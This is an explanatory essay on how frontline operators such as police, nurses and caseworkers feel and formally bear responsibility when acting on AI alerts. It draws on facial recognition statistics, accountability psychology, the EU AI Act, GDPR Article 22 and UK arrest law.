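# Felt accountability and formal responsibility among frontline operators who act on AI alerts

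## What an operator decides when an alert arrives

Police officers, control-room staff, nurses, caseworkers and security guards increasingly work with software that scans a stream of people or records and flags cases that may need action. It might send an alert because a face resembles one on a police list, a bag may hold a weapon, or a patient may be about to deteriorate. The operator is the person who receives the alert and decides whether to act on it, or the colleague who carries out the response. Rules usually name somebody as responsible for that decision. Operators may feel more or less answerable for it than they formally are, and how much they could have changed is a separate question.

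Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, observes that public bodies mostly use algorithms to inform a human decision and seldom use them to make the final one. She argues that responsibility must therefore lie with people, and she names both the suppliers of a system and the bodies that buy and use it. This still leaves much to dispute about which person answers for what.

Live facial recognition is a convenient case because British police publish their procedures and results. Cameras in a public place film passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used the technology, according to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science office.

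### From the camera to the response

The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the professional guidance for police forces in England and Wales, describes how an alert is produced and reviewed. Staff first choose pictures for the watchlist, and the software turns each face into a set of numbers called a template. During a deployment, the camera films the crowd, and the software finds the faces in each frame, makes a template of each one and compares it with those on the watchlist. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and a score above a preset threshold triggers an alert. Trained staff then review the alert and decide whether to act on it.

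The threshold matters a great deal to the operator, who usually has little say in it. A senior officer approves the minimum in advance. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but more wanted people pass undetected. London's Metropolitan Police used 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1, at every deployment in its public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

An operator compares two pictures side by side on a screen, one from the camera and one from the watchlist, in a check officially called adjudication. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) lists factors staff should consider, including glare, rain, a head covering, or a person who was eating or looking down as they passed. Under Essex Police's (2026) procedure, the person at the screen notifies a colleague on the street only if they believe the match is correct. The colleague approaches the person, confirms their identity from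 documents or with a fingerprint device, and decides what happens next. Both staff members are operators in the sense used above, although police documents use the word only for the one at the screen.

Responding to an alert can involve several officers. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), which cover immigration checks at ports, a police officer reviews the alert and refers it to an immigration officer. If that officer agrees, they send a description to another immigration officer, who approaches the passenger.

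| Step | Who acts | What they know | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | Staff who choose the pictures | Why the police want the person; how old and clear the picture is | Whether the person will come past |
| Threshold | Senior officer who authorises the deployment | The trade-off between false and missed alerts | How many wanted people will be in the crowd |
| Screen | Operator who compares the pictures | How alike the two faces look; conditions at the camera | Who the passer-by is |
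| Response | Officer who approaches | The person's answers, papers and perhaps fingerprints | Often, how good the match looked on the screen |

The Home Office insists that the approaching officer make their own final decision and be satisfied that there is a match before engaging with anyone. The last row fits awkwardly with this, because an officer who receives only a description has seen less of the evidence than two colleagues who don't have the final say.

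### How many alerts are right

Suppose the cameras scan 10,000 faces, and 10 of them belong to wanted people. The system detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. These rates are plausible, since the College of Policing uses both to illustrate its definitions, and Essex Police and the Home Office both treat one false alert per thousand faces as their limit.

Nine of the ten wanted people set off an alert. So do about ten of the other 9,990. The operator therefore receives about 19 alerts, of which nine are right, or 47%. That share is the positive predictive value: of all the alerts that arrive, how many turn out to be correct. If *p* is the proportion of wanted people in the crowd, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alert rate, then

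positive predictive value = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

The result often surprises people because the system errs on only one stranger in a thousand. With 999 strangers for every wanted person, however, that error rate produces about one false alert per wanted person. The share of correct alerts also depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows beforehand. In the same crowd, about 90% of alerts would be right if 100 people were wanted, but only about 8% if one were.

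Actual police figures can be far better than this. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, or 99.5%. According to EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026), police in Western Australia recorded nine incorrect alerts out of 292 in a five-month trial, so about 97% were correct. The Metropolitan Police's result is mainly due to its low false alert rate, which it puts at 0.0003%, some 300 times lower than the rate in the example.

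That percentage is easy to misread because it is a share of the more than three million faces the force scanned, as BBC News reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, whereas an operator needs to know what share of alerts are false. In a pilot by the British Transport Police, the railway force, cameras scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by the campaign group Big Brother Watch that cites the newspaper *Metro*. One error in 330,000 is also about 0.0003%, so the railway cameras did as well per face as the Metropolitan Police's, yet their only alert was wrong. A single alert is a tiny sample, but this result is what the formula predicts when hardly anyone on the watchlist walks by.

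### Obeying, dismissing and checking

The arrangement is worth having because the operator checks each alert before deciding whether to stop someone. In the example, an operator who acted on every alert would stop 19 people, ten of them for no reason. Dismissing every alert would avoid those ten stops but let nine wanted people go, which would defeat the purpose of the cameras.

In an invented example, an operator receives 19 alerts and sorts them into four groups: eight false alerts correctly rejected, two false alerts accepted, eight true alerts accepted, and one true alert rejected by mistake.

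| | The person is wanted | The person is somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator acts** | Acting rightly: 8 | Acting wrongly: 2 |
| **Operator dismisses** | Dismissing wrongly: 1 | Dismissing rightly: 8 |

Now officers stop ten people and eight of the stops are correct, but one wanted person gets away. Each decision is labelled by whether the person was actually wanted, so an operator can look carefully, reason well and still have the decision labelled an error.

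The common worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated signal, or the absence of one, without enough checking. In the example, the tenth wanted person set off no alert, so an officer who relies on the screen has no reason to look up as that person passes. Good systems may make the problem worse because they give operators little practice at spotting wrong alerts. At the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 rate, an operator would see about 200 right alerts for each wrong one.

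Some operators have followed an AI system's signal too readily. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes arrests in Florida in which police treated facial recognition results as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest in the United States, when they should have treated them as leads to investigate. The cause could be automation bias, but it could equally be haste or bad training, and the arrests alone are not enough to tell which.

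An operator who receives a correct match must still decide what to do. The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 true alerts in 2024–25 led to 962 arrests, fewer than half. The force's log lists 15 alerts outside Tooting Broadway station on 26 March 2026, all true, followed by two arrests, one other outcome and 12 cases of no action. A person may, for instance, be on a watchlist because of court conditions and be complying with them. Essex Police tells its officers that an alert on its own should not ordinarily be enough for an arrest or detention. The software helps the operator judge whether this is the right person, but the operator must also judge, without its help, whether there is a lawful reason to act.

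Some of the four results come to light more often than others. When police correctly act on an alert, they make an arrest and count it. If they stop the wrong person, that person knows they are not the suspect and can complain, call a journalist or sue. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Dismissing an alert leaves much less evidence, whether or not the dismissal was correct, because the passer-by walks on and usually never learns that there was an alert.

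Police records do little to correct this. The College of Policing defines a false alert as one where the operator, without speaking to the person, determines that the two pictures show different people. A wrongly dismissed alert is therefore counted as a software error. The Metropolitan Police's log separates false alerts that officers confirmed from those they did not, and it lists all 13 false alerts from January to early September 2026 as confirmed. On the College's definitions, officers discovered each mistake only after approaching someone. Either the operators at the screen never rejected a match, or the log omits their rejections. In both cases, an outsider cannot tell how often operators wrongly dismiss alerts.

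Police forces can measure how often the system fails to alert on someone it should. They can put police staff on a special watchlist, send them through the crowd and count how many the system detects. The same method would also test the operators if a force recorded which of those alerts they dismissed.

Which mistakes come to light varies by job. If a nurse dismisses a correct alert, the patient is still in the bed, and the whole ward may know about the mistake by evening. Unnecessary treatment there tends to stay hidden, because a patient who receives it and remains well looks like a success. A security guard who lets a real weapon through may find out within minutes or hear nothing for years.

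### Four senses of responsibility

When one of these decisions goes wrong, the question "Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) take the four senses from philosophy and law.

Role responsibility concerns whose job something is. At the ports, the decision to engage with a passenger belongs to the immigration officer who approaches them, even if the colleague at the screen fully supports it.

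Causal responsibility concerns whose choice changed the outcome. Essex Police had three false alerts in a short time and traced them to the quality of the watchlist pictures. Whoever loaded those pictures helped to cause all three alerts. An operator who acted on one would also have contributed to the outcome, but how much depends on whether a closer look at the screen could have revealed the mistake. Douer and Meyer propose a formula for the operator's average share of causal responsibility.

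Legal responsibility concerns whom a court can punish or order to pay. The Florida man in the CBS News report is suing over his arrest, and in such a case a court can hold an individual, an employer or nobody liable.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Two nurses with identical job descriptions might each dismiss the same correct alert, one because she wants to finish her coffee and the other because she is resuscitating the patient in the next bed. Most people would blame only the first, even if the harm were the same.

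The four do not always occur together, and automation can separate them. Douer and Meyer point out that an operator may carry full legal responsibility for a bad outcome while having contributed very little to it. The operator may lack the authority to do what the role demands, or may have the authority but be unable to see how the system works. Even when the operator is free to overrule the system at any time, chance and the system's error rates may determine nearly all of the outcome.

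Role and legal responsibility together make up formal responsibility, meaning the duties and liabilities that law, contract or procedure assign to a person or organisation, regardless of what anyone feels about them. The account holder is the person or body entitled to demand an explanation and judge it, such as a supervisor, an inspector or a court.

Felt accountability is a person's expectation that they will have to explain a decision to someone who will judge it and can reward or punish them for it. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, treat it as a state of mind that can differ between two people under the same rules.

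An officer may therefore feel that the software is responsible for a stop, or lie awake over a match that three other people approved. When is felt accountability weaker than formal responsibility, and when is it stronger? When it is strong, what problems remain for an operator who has four seconds, two blurred pictures and no power to change the threshold?

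## How people come to feel accountable

In 2011, the management scholars Angela Hall and Gerald Ferris named three parts of felt accountability: an expected evaluation, an audience that matters to the person, and rewards or sanctions that depend on the evaluation. Hall and colleagues add a fourth, the possibility of having to explain oneself.

Any of these could be missing for an operator who has just dismissed a face match. If the software keeps no record of dismissals, she has no reason to expect an evaluation. A manager who only counts her dismissals each month evaluates her without asking for an explanation. An inspector in another city may be entitled to ask for one, but he isn't an audience that matters to her if she has never heard of him. A researcher who interviews her anonymously may ask probing questions, but she won't lose a promotion over her answers.

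Operators can feel accountable even if no one ever evaluates them. An operator will feel accountable if she wrongly believes that a supervisor replays every alert, but may not if the supervisor replays them in secret. This view of accountability as a state of mind comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose model has shaped most research on the subject. He assumed that people care about their image and standing, and so prepare to defend their decisions to whoever may judge them. If he is right, a rule affects an operator only through what she has noticed and believes about it. In *Understanding Felt Accountability*, Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021) surveyed the heads of public agencies and found that felt accountability had more to do with how ministries dealt with them in practice than with the agencies' formal status.

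Researchers disagree about whether people can feel accountable to their own conscience. Some say they can, while others require an outside audience and call the private version responsibility. On the stricter definition, an operator who feels uneasy about dismissing an alert, but is certain that nobody will ever ask about it, feels responsible but not accountable.

### How people prepare to defend a decision

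Tetlock's model predicts how people will think when they expect to explain themselves. It assumes that they save mental effort where they can. Their response depends on whether they have already committed themselves to a position and whether they know what the person they must answer to thinks.

People who have not yet decided tend to adopt the opinion of the person they answer to, if they know it. This spares them the work of weighing the arguments and gives them a position that is easy to defend. If they don't know that person's opinion, they have to imagine what a critic might say and test their reasoning against it, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. Once they have committed to a decision, changing their mind would look weak, so they put most of their effort into finding reasons they were right.

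In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested these predictions on 325 people. Participants gave their opinions on four disputed subjects, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The researchers promised some participants complete anonymity and told the others to expect a recorded conversation in which they would justify their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, others afterwards.

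The researchers then scored how complex each person's thoughts were. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric received the lowest score. Someone who felt that some crimes deserved death, but worried about executing an innocent person, scored higher. As predicted, people shifted towards the audience's views when they knew them, thought in more complex ways when they didn't, and defended positions they had already taken.

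A supervisor's effect on an operator could therefore depend on whether she knows what he wants and when he asks about her decision. If she knows that he hates letting suspects go, she has an easy reason to act on a doubtful match, or to dismiss it if she knows that he hates complaints. She has most reason to examine the pictures critically when she expects him to ask about her decision but can't guess which answer he would like. If he asks only after a complaint about a wrongful stop, she may look at the two pictures again and find resemblances she had not noticed before.

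However, a political discussion is very different from work in a control room. Participants had several minutes to set out their thoughts, and there was no correct answer. An operator with four seconds to respond may be strongly motivated to be self-critical but not have time.

Agreement with the account holder may also be shallow. Government Executive (2017) describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards their audience's position and return to their own when the audience disappears. An operator who checks carefully during an inspection may return to old habits the next day. The effect of justifying a past decision is harder to undo, because it tends to make people more extreme and rigid.

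Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, increases it or has no effect. According to Hall and colleagues' summary of the review, judgement typically improves when people learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to somebody whose views they don't know. Simply telling operators that they are accountable could therefore make their decisions better or worse.

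Detailed written rules may affect people in the same way as a supervisor whose opinions are well known. *Accountable for What?* proposes that civil servants can learn from a detailed rule what whoever they answer to wants, so they need less effort to reach a defensible decision, whereas a vague standard requires them to weigh the case. An operator would have more to think about if told to be satisfied that the match is correct than if told to approach anyone whose score exceeds 0.64. The evidence for this is weak. Two experiments gave tentative support to the idea that general standards increase effort, and none to the related idea that specific standards make decisions more impartial.

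### Judging the method or the result

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision, which researchers call process accountability, or for how it turned out, which they call outcome accountability. Suppose an operator checks a facial recognition alert by enlarging both pictures and allowing for glare, but wrongly concludes that they show the same man, and the police stop him. A supervisor who judges the process may find nothing to criticise, while one who judges the outcome considers only that the police stopped an innocent man.

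Early experiments supported judging people on their process rather than their outcomes. Hall and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, which linked outcome accountability to poorer decisions and more stress. Later results were mixed. In one experiment with a complex two-stage task, outcome accountability improved performance in the first stage and process accountability improved it in the second. In another, people judged on outcomes did better when they had to consider how several features combined, and people judged on process did better when they could simply add the features up. Comparing faces may be more like considering how features combine, though neither experiment tested it.

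In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe the risks of using outcomes or process to judge intelligence analysts, who, like operators, must decide whether uncertain signs amount to a threat. Judging outcomes can punish analysts for events they could not control and encourage them to stay close to the consensus so that they are not alone if they are wrong. Judging process can degenerate into paperwork meant to deflect awkward questions. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour process accountability but also points out blind spots in that research.

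When nearly every alert is correct, a supervisor who looks only at results will rarely find fault with an operator who accepts every alert. A checklist might reveal that the operator isn't looking at the images, unless she has learned to tick "images compared" without comparing them.

### Answering to several people at once

Participants in these experiments usually answer to one person, but public employees rarely do. Sjors Overman and Thomas Schillemans adapted the psychology to government in a 2022 article, *A public administration theory of felt accountability*. According to *Theoretical and conceptual work*, the Accountable Governance research project's summary of its papers, they argue that the theory must include an employee's professional role, the standing of the various account holders and what each demands.

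A nurse and a technician may both see a hospital alert for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the nurse has been trained to regard the patient's condition as her concern. She may answer to a doctor who can criticise her within the hour and to a regulator who might do so in two years, and she will probably think more about the doctor. The doctor may ask why she called him for nothing, the regulator whether she followed the protocol, and the patient's family why nobody came sooner, so she could satisfy one of them and fail the others.

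Political scientists have studied this problem among what they call street-level bureaucrats: police officers, teachers, inspectors and others who apply public policy to individual people. Hupe and Hill (2007), in *Street-level bureaucracy and public accountability*, laid the foundations of a framework in which these workers answer to several groups at once, some formally and some informally. *Serving Many Masters* added the market to this framework, since private firms now deliver many public services. A contract security guard, for instance, may worry about the paying client as well as the law on searching people.

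Thomann, Maxia and Ege (2023), in *How street-level dilemmas and politics shape divergence*, added workers' political convictions. Their version covers the state's rules, professional standards, citizens' needs, the market and the worker's own principles, and each worker weighs these differently. Workers face a dilemma when something they care about conflicts with the rules, and Thomann and colleagues expected such dilemmas to make them more likely to depart from official policy.

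British universities require lecturers to report students they suspect of becoming radicalised. Researchers described a student who sympathised with a group that approved of violence, and asked 809 social science lecturers how likely they were to report the student. Lecturers who felt that the duty conflicted with their other commitments were less willing to do so. About nine in ten did not regard the duty as a major priority in their work, and one interviewee placed responsibilities to the government on the "outermost circle". Only about 5% of the lecturers contacted responded, and the answers concern intentions, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

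Like operators, the lecturers notice a possible sign of danger and must decide whether to start an official response. A caseworker who receives a fraud alert might close the case after a brief look because she believes the software unfairly singles out poor families. She may feel strongly accountable to the family and her profession, even though she would seem to her manager to lack any sense of accountability.

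### Predictions for an operator

Taken together, this work suggests five predictions about how accountable an operator will feel.

1. Operators will feel more accountable if others can identify them. Someone whose name appears beside each decision should feel this more than someone who shares a login. TheorizeIt's *Accountability theory* describes research by Anthony Vance, Paul Lowry and Dennis Eggett, who showed over 300 users different versions of the screens in a sensitive records system. Features that made users feel identifiable, monitored and open to evaluation, or aware of other users, increased felt accountability and reduced their stated intention to break the access rules.

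2. Operators will feel more accountable if they expect to explain their decisions, and the expectation will improve their checking only if it comes before they decide. Hall and colleagues cite a workplace study in which closer monitoring by managers increased felt accountability. An operator who first hears of a review when a complaint arrives can no longer change the decision and can only defend it.

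3. Operators will respond better to an account holder whom they consider legitimate and expert. Schillemans and colleagues suggest that people who expect scrutiny from someone they do not respect may resort to gaming, lying or obstruction. An operator might, for example, write notes to satisfy a reviewer who has never worked at a screen. *In search of the silver lining* (2025), based on 148 interviews with European police officers, found that officers' responses to criticism depended on what they thought lay behind it.

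4. Discretion, the room to choose between courses of action, will make accountability easier to bear and may make it stronger. An operator who must act on every alert has little to explain. However, Schillemans and colleagues also describe a line of reasoning in which less autonomy brings superiors closer and so increases the feeling. The evidence on strain is clearer, since Hall and colleagues report a study in which autonomy neutralised the effect of accountability on job tension.

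5. Operators will feel less accountable if they share the decision with many others, especially if nobody can tell who contributed what. The person at the screen can count on a colleague in the street to catch a mistake, while that colleague assumes that the screen operator has already checked.

Some of these predictions are better supported than others. Hall and colleagues found plenty of theory about how the working environment makes people feel accountable, but no study that had tested four main features of that environment as causes: whom people answer to, whether they answer for process or outcome, how important the matter is, and how many demands they face at once.

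### Why following the alert may be easiest to defend

An operator who wants to avoid blame has to compare two possible embarrassments. She may act on a false alert, or she may override a true one, meaning that she decides not to do what it indicates. Let *q* be the probability that the alert is right, given everything she can see. Let *A* be the blame she expects for acting on a false alert and *D* the blame for dismissing a true one, with both figures allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. Acting brings expected blame of (1 − *q*) × *A*, and dismissing brings *q* × *D*. Acting is therefore safer for her when

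*q* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*).

A nurse might expect nine times as much blame for missing a deteriorating patient as for calling a doctor unnecessarily. With *A* at 1 and *D* at 9, the formula gives a threshold of 10%. She protects herself by following any alert with a higher chance than that of being right, even if she thinks most alerts are wrong.

Facial recognition should produce the opposite result, because wrongful stops are discovered more often than wrongful dismissals. If *A* is 3 and *D* is 1, acting is safer only when the alert is more than 75% likely to be right. In the earlier example, 47% of alerts were right, so an operator would be safer dismissing any she could not judge from the pictures.

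But the alert can change those numbers. An operator who stops the wrong person can point out that the system flagged him, which may reduce *A* from 3 to 1. If she dismisses the alert and the man later turns out to be dangerous, the log will show that she was warned, which may raise *D* from 1 to 2. Acting then becomes safer above 33%, so she should follow the alert, even though the faces and the software's accuracy are the same as before.

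These figures are invented, and real operators do not calculate blame this way, but the example shows why accountability could produce the behaviour that people attribute to automation bias. An operator can guess that managers who bought a system want staff to use it, so following its alerts is easy to defend, and she may follow one without trusting it. Where managers worry mainly about complaints, or where everybody ignores the alarms, dismissing the alert could be just as easy to defend.

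The decision that best protects the operator may be the wrong one for everyone else. If *A* and *D* stood for the harm each mistake does to the public, the same formula would give the point at which she ought to act. Accountability helps when the blame she expects is roughly proportional to that harm, which is unlikely when one kind of mistake stays hidden.

Assigning blame correctly would not make the operator better at recognising faces. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with three forecasters who are equally good at detecting whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. They make different mistakes because one raises the alarm on slight evidence, another waits for strong evidence, and the third is in between. Accountability improves skill only if it changes what information people obtain or how they use it.

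A worried operator might therefore become more accurate by looking for longer or asking for a clearer picture. If the person will leave the station in four seconds and no clearer picture exists, worry can change which mistakes the operator makes but cannot prevent them.

### When the feeling and the formal duty differ

Felt accountability can be high when formal responsibility is low, and vice versa. The examples below are invented, and both scales are actually continuous.

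| | High formal responsibility | Low formal responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| **High felt accountability** | An immigration officer has the final decision on whether to approach a passenger and expects her manager to ask for her reasons. | A hospital technician promptly passes on an alert, as his job requires, but help comes too late. He expects the family to ask whether he could have done more. |
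| **Low felt accountability** | An officer must satisfy himself that a match is correct, but approaches without checking because a colleague at the screen has already accepted it. | A constable assigned to other duties hears about an alert on the radio and leaves it to the team responsible. |

The technician's experience resembles what the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret. His 1976 essay *Moral Luck* describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any bystander, however sorry the bystander is, because he was the one who did it. Other people will try to console him by telling him he was not to blame, but Williams thought they would also have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

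Agent-regret differs from felt accountability because it doesn't require an audience. The two can easily occur together, as when the driver imagines having to face the child's parents. An officer who carefully checks a match and then stops an innocent woman in front of her children may feel that he owes her an explanation, whatever the procedure says. His distress would be understandable, perhaps even admirable, but it would not be an admission of fault or evidence that he had decided carelessly, and his employer would be wrong to expect a favourable report to end it.

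Conversely, someone can have a formal duty but barely feel it. This often involves the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson discussed in 1980. So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible for the result. A wrongful stop can involve whoever chose a poor watchlist picture, the senior officer who approved the threshold, the operator who accepted the match and the officer who made the approach. Each could truthfully say that the stop would not have happened without the others. That would be a poor excuse for an officer whose job was to make an independent check, but it helps explain why he might not feel that the decision was his.

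Another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. He reasoned that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. If a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, its makers and users may both fail to meet that condition, and it may be unfair to blame anyone.

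His argument is about who deserves blame, so it does not directly predict what anyone will feel. But an operator could similarly think, "I don't know why it flagged him, so how can this be my fault?" How reasonable this is depends on the alert. Someone comparing two faces doesn't need to understand the software to notice that one man is 20 years older than the other. A nurse who receives a risk score may have no such way to check it, especially if the patient still looks well and the score draws on patterns that no clinician would recognise. Her formal duty to use her own judgement could then require information she doesn't have.

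### Fear of blame and a sense of duty

A sceptic could say that this research is about fear. The definition includes sanctions, and the calculation above assumes the operator wants to stay out of trouble. Hall and colleagues cite studies that link felt accountability to job tension, emotional exhaustion, depressed mood and avoidance of decisions. If felt accountability is just fear, an organisation that increases it may just frighten its staff more.

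Police officers' reactions suggest that fear is only part of felt accountability. Overman, Neo and Hall (2026), in *The Emotional Backlash of Public Accountability*, drew on 98 hours of observation and 12 interviews with officers in the Netherlands and the United States. Legal accountability could cause anxiety and distress, but officers associated answering to their peers with relief and answering to the mayor with pride. They found bureaucratic systems frustrating but accepted them. Their reactions depended on how much power they had over the situation and on whether the demand was relevant to police work, expected and, in their view, fair. The study was small and did not concern alerts.

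The sceptic is still right that the definition does not separate fear of blame from a sense of duty. Two operators may both expect questions and feel accountable, though one dreads the questions and the other thinks the public is entitled to ask them. Researchers could help distinguish the motives by asking operators whether they consider the people they answer to legitimate, and by studying how they behave when they are sure nobody is recording it. An operator who mainly fears blame has little reason to examine an unlogged alert carefully, but one with a sense of duty has as much reason as if it were logged.

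## What laws and procedures assign to the operator and to the organisation

An operator's formal responsibility depends on statutes, court judgments and procedures, not on whether the operator fears blame or feels a sense of duty. Several of these rules can apply to one alert. If an alert leads to a wrongful stop, the police force may have to answer for its choice of software under one law and the officer for her reasons for making the stop under another.

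### Who has duties under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets out in some detail what a person needs to oversee software. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, border control and welfare. The Act has its own, confusing definition of "operator", which covers anyone who makes or supplies an AI system, or who uses one under their own authority, as a hospital might (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up version of the text). A nurse employed by the hospital is not an operator, because she uses the system under the hospital's authority.

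Article 14, on human oversight, mainly binds the company that develops the system. The company must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

The Act only requires the company to make these things possible, not the nurse to do them. A company that gives a nurse no way to disregard an alert probably breaches Article 14, but a nurse who gives in to automation bias does not breach it.

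Article 26 binds the organisation that uses the system. The organisation must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator. It must ensure that any input data it controls are suitable. The Act does not apply in Essex, but Essex Police traced three false alerts to poor watchlist pictures. Under this last duty, the force would be responsible for those pictures, however carefully an operator compared them.

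An employee's own duties come from her contract, her profession's rules and the general law. Her employer can add to them by writing "check every alert for errors" into a procedure. The employer would still breach Article 26 of the EU AI Act if it gave her no training or forbade her to overrule the software.

For facial recognition and other software that identifies people at a distance, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

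How much a second check helps depends largely on whether it is done "separately". The operator in the earlier example accepted two of ten false alerts and 89% of true ones. If a second person made mistakes at the same rates but independently, both would accept only 4% of false alerts (0.2 × 0.2), but also only 79% of true alerts, because either of them could wrongly reject one. If the second person simply trusts the first, 20% of false alerts still get through, each confirmed by two people. Real checkers probably fall somewhere in between, since they look at the same blurred picture.

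EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second checker in policing, immigration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so police officers may never get one.

### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes policing, border control and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

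The duties will generally cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, so a private security firm could keep using an old system for years without having to comply. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their employees understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding. The amendment kept the stricter requirement in Article 26 that people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary competence and training. Organisations owe only the weaker duty to operators who receive alerts from other systems.

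### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's rights, for instance by letting them ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

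In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) made it harder for an organisation to avoid all this by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked what it knew about her. The company told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers decided whom to lend to.

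The CJEU disagreed, interpreting "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The scoring was automated, and the German court had found that a bank would almost always refuse a loan if the score was too low. The score therefore already significantly affected the applicant, and calculating it counted as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges were worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank were treated as making a decision. The bank would be responsible but would generally lack the information to explain SCHUFA's scoring, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

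A caseworker who receives fraud alerts could be in a similar position to the bank. If she suspends benefits nearly every time the software gives a claimant a high score, a court might treat the score as the decision, even though she signs the letter. The welfare office would then need a legal basis for automated decisions and would have to provide the safeguards.

The judgment sets no percentage for how strongly someone must rely on a score. An operator's high rate of agreement with the software proves little when nearly every alert is right. It would be more informative to see how she responds to wrong alerts and whether she considers anything the software did not use.

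Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed loosening it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that this would abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. An early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change, according to an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). National governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on the final text were still to come, White reported the next day (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

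The GDPR does not cover police work, but a separate EU directive applies a similar rule to it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. An officer who only clicks "confirm" might not count as meaningfully involved.

### A police officer's grounds for a stop

Under British facial recognition procedures, the officer who approaches the person makes the final decision, even after a colleague at the screen has accepted the match. The general law on stops and arrests determines what that officer must be able to justify.

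In England, a police officer may approach people and ask them questions, but has no general power to make them identify themselves. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 gives the power to arrest without a warrant to the individual constable, who normally needs reasonable grounds for suspecting an offence and for believing that the arrest is necessary.

In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), an officer had arrested a man after a briefing by a superior. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an officer can base suspicion on what other people report, but that an order to make the arrest is not enough. In *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001), the Court of Appeal accepted that an entry on the national police computer can give an officer grounds for suspicion if nothing calls for further inquiry.

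If courts apply the same reasoning to facial recognition, an alert could contribute to an officer's grounds. She could cite the system's match to a man wanted for robbery, her colleague's comparison of the pictures, and the false name the suspect gave. An instruction from control to bring him in would not give her grounds by itself. An officer who has received only a description may therefore need to ask her colleague how good the match looked and why the man is wanted. Her formal duty assumes she has time to ask before he disappears into the station.

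A police officer who makes a mistake when acting on an AI alert can face discipline and sometimes prosecution. A civil claim usually goes to her chief constable, whom the Police Act 1996 makes liable for unlawful acts by officers on duty. The court can therefore examine the officer's reasons even if she does not have to pay damages.

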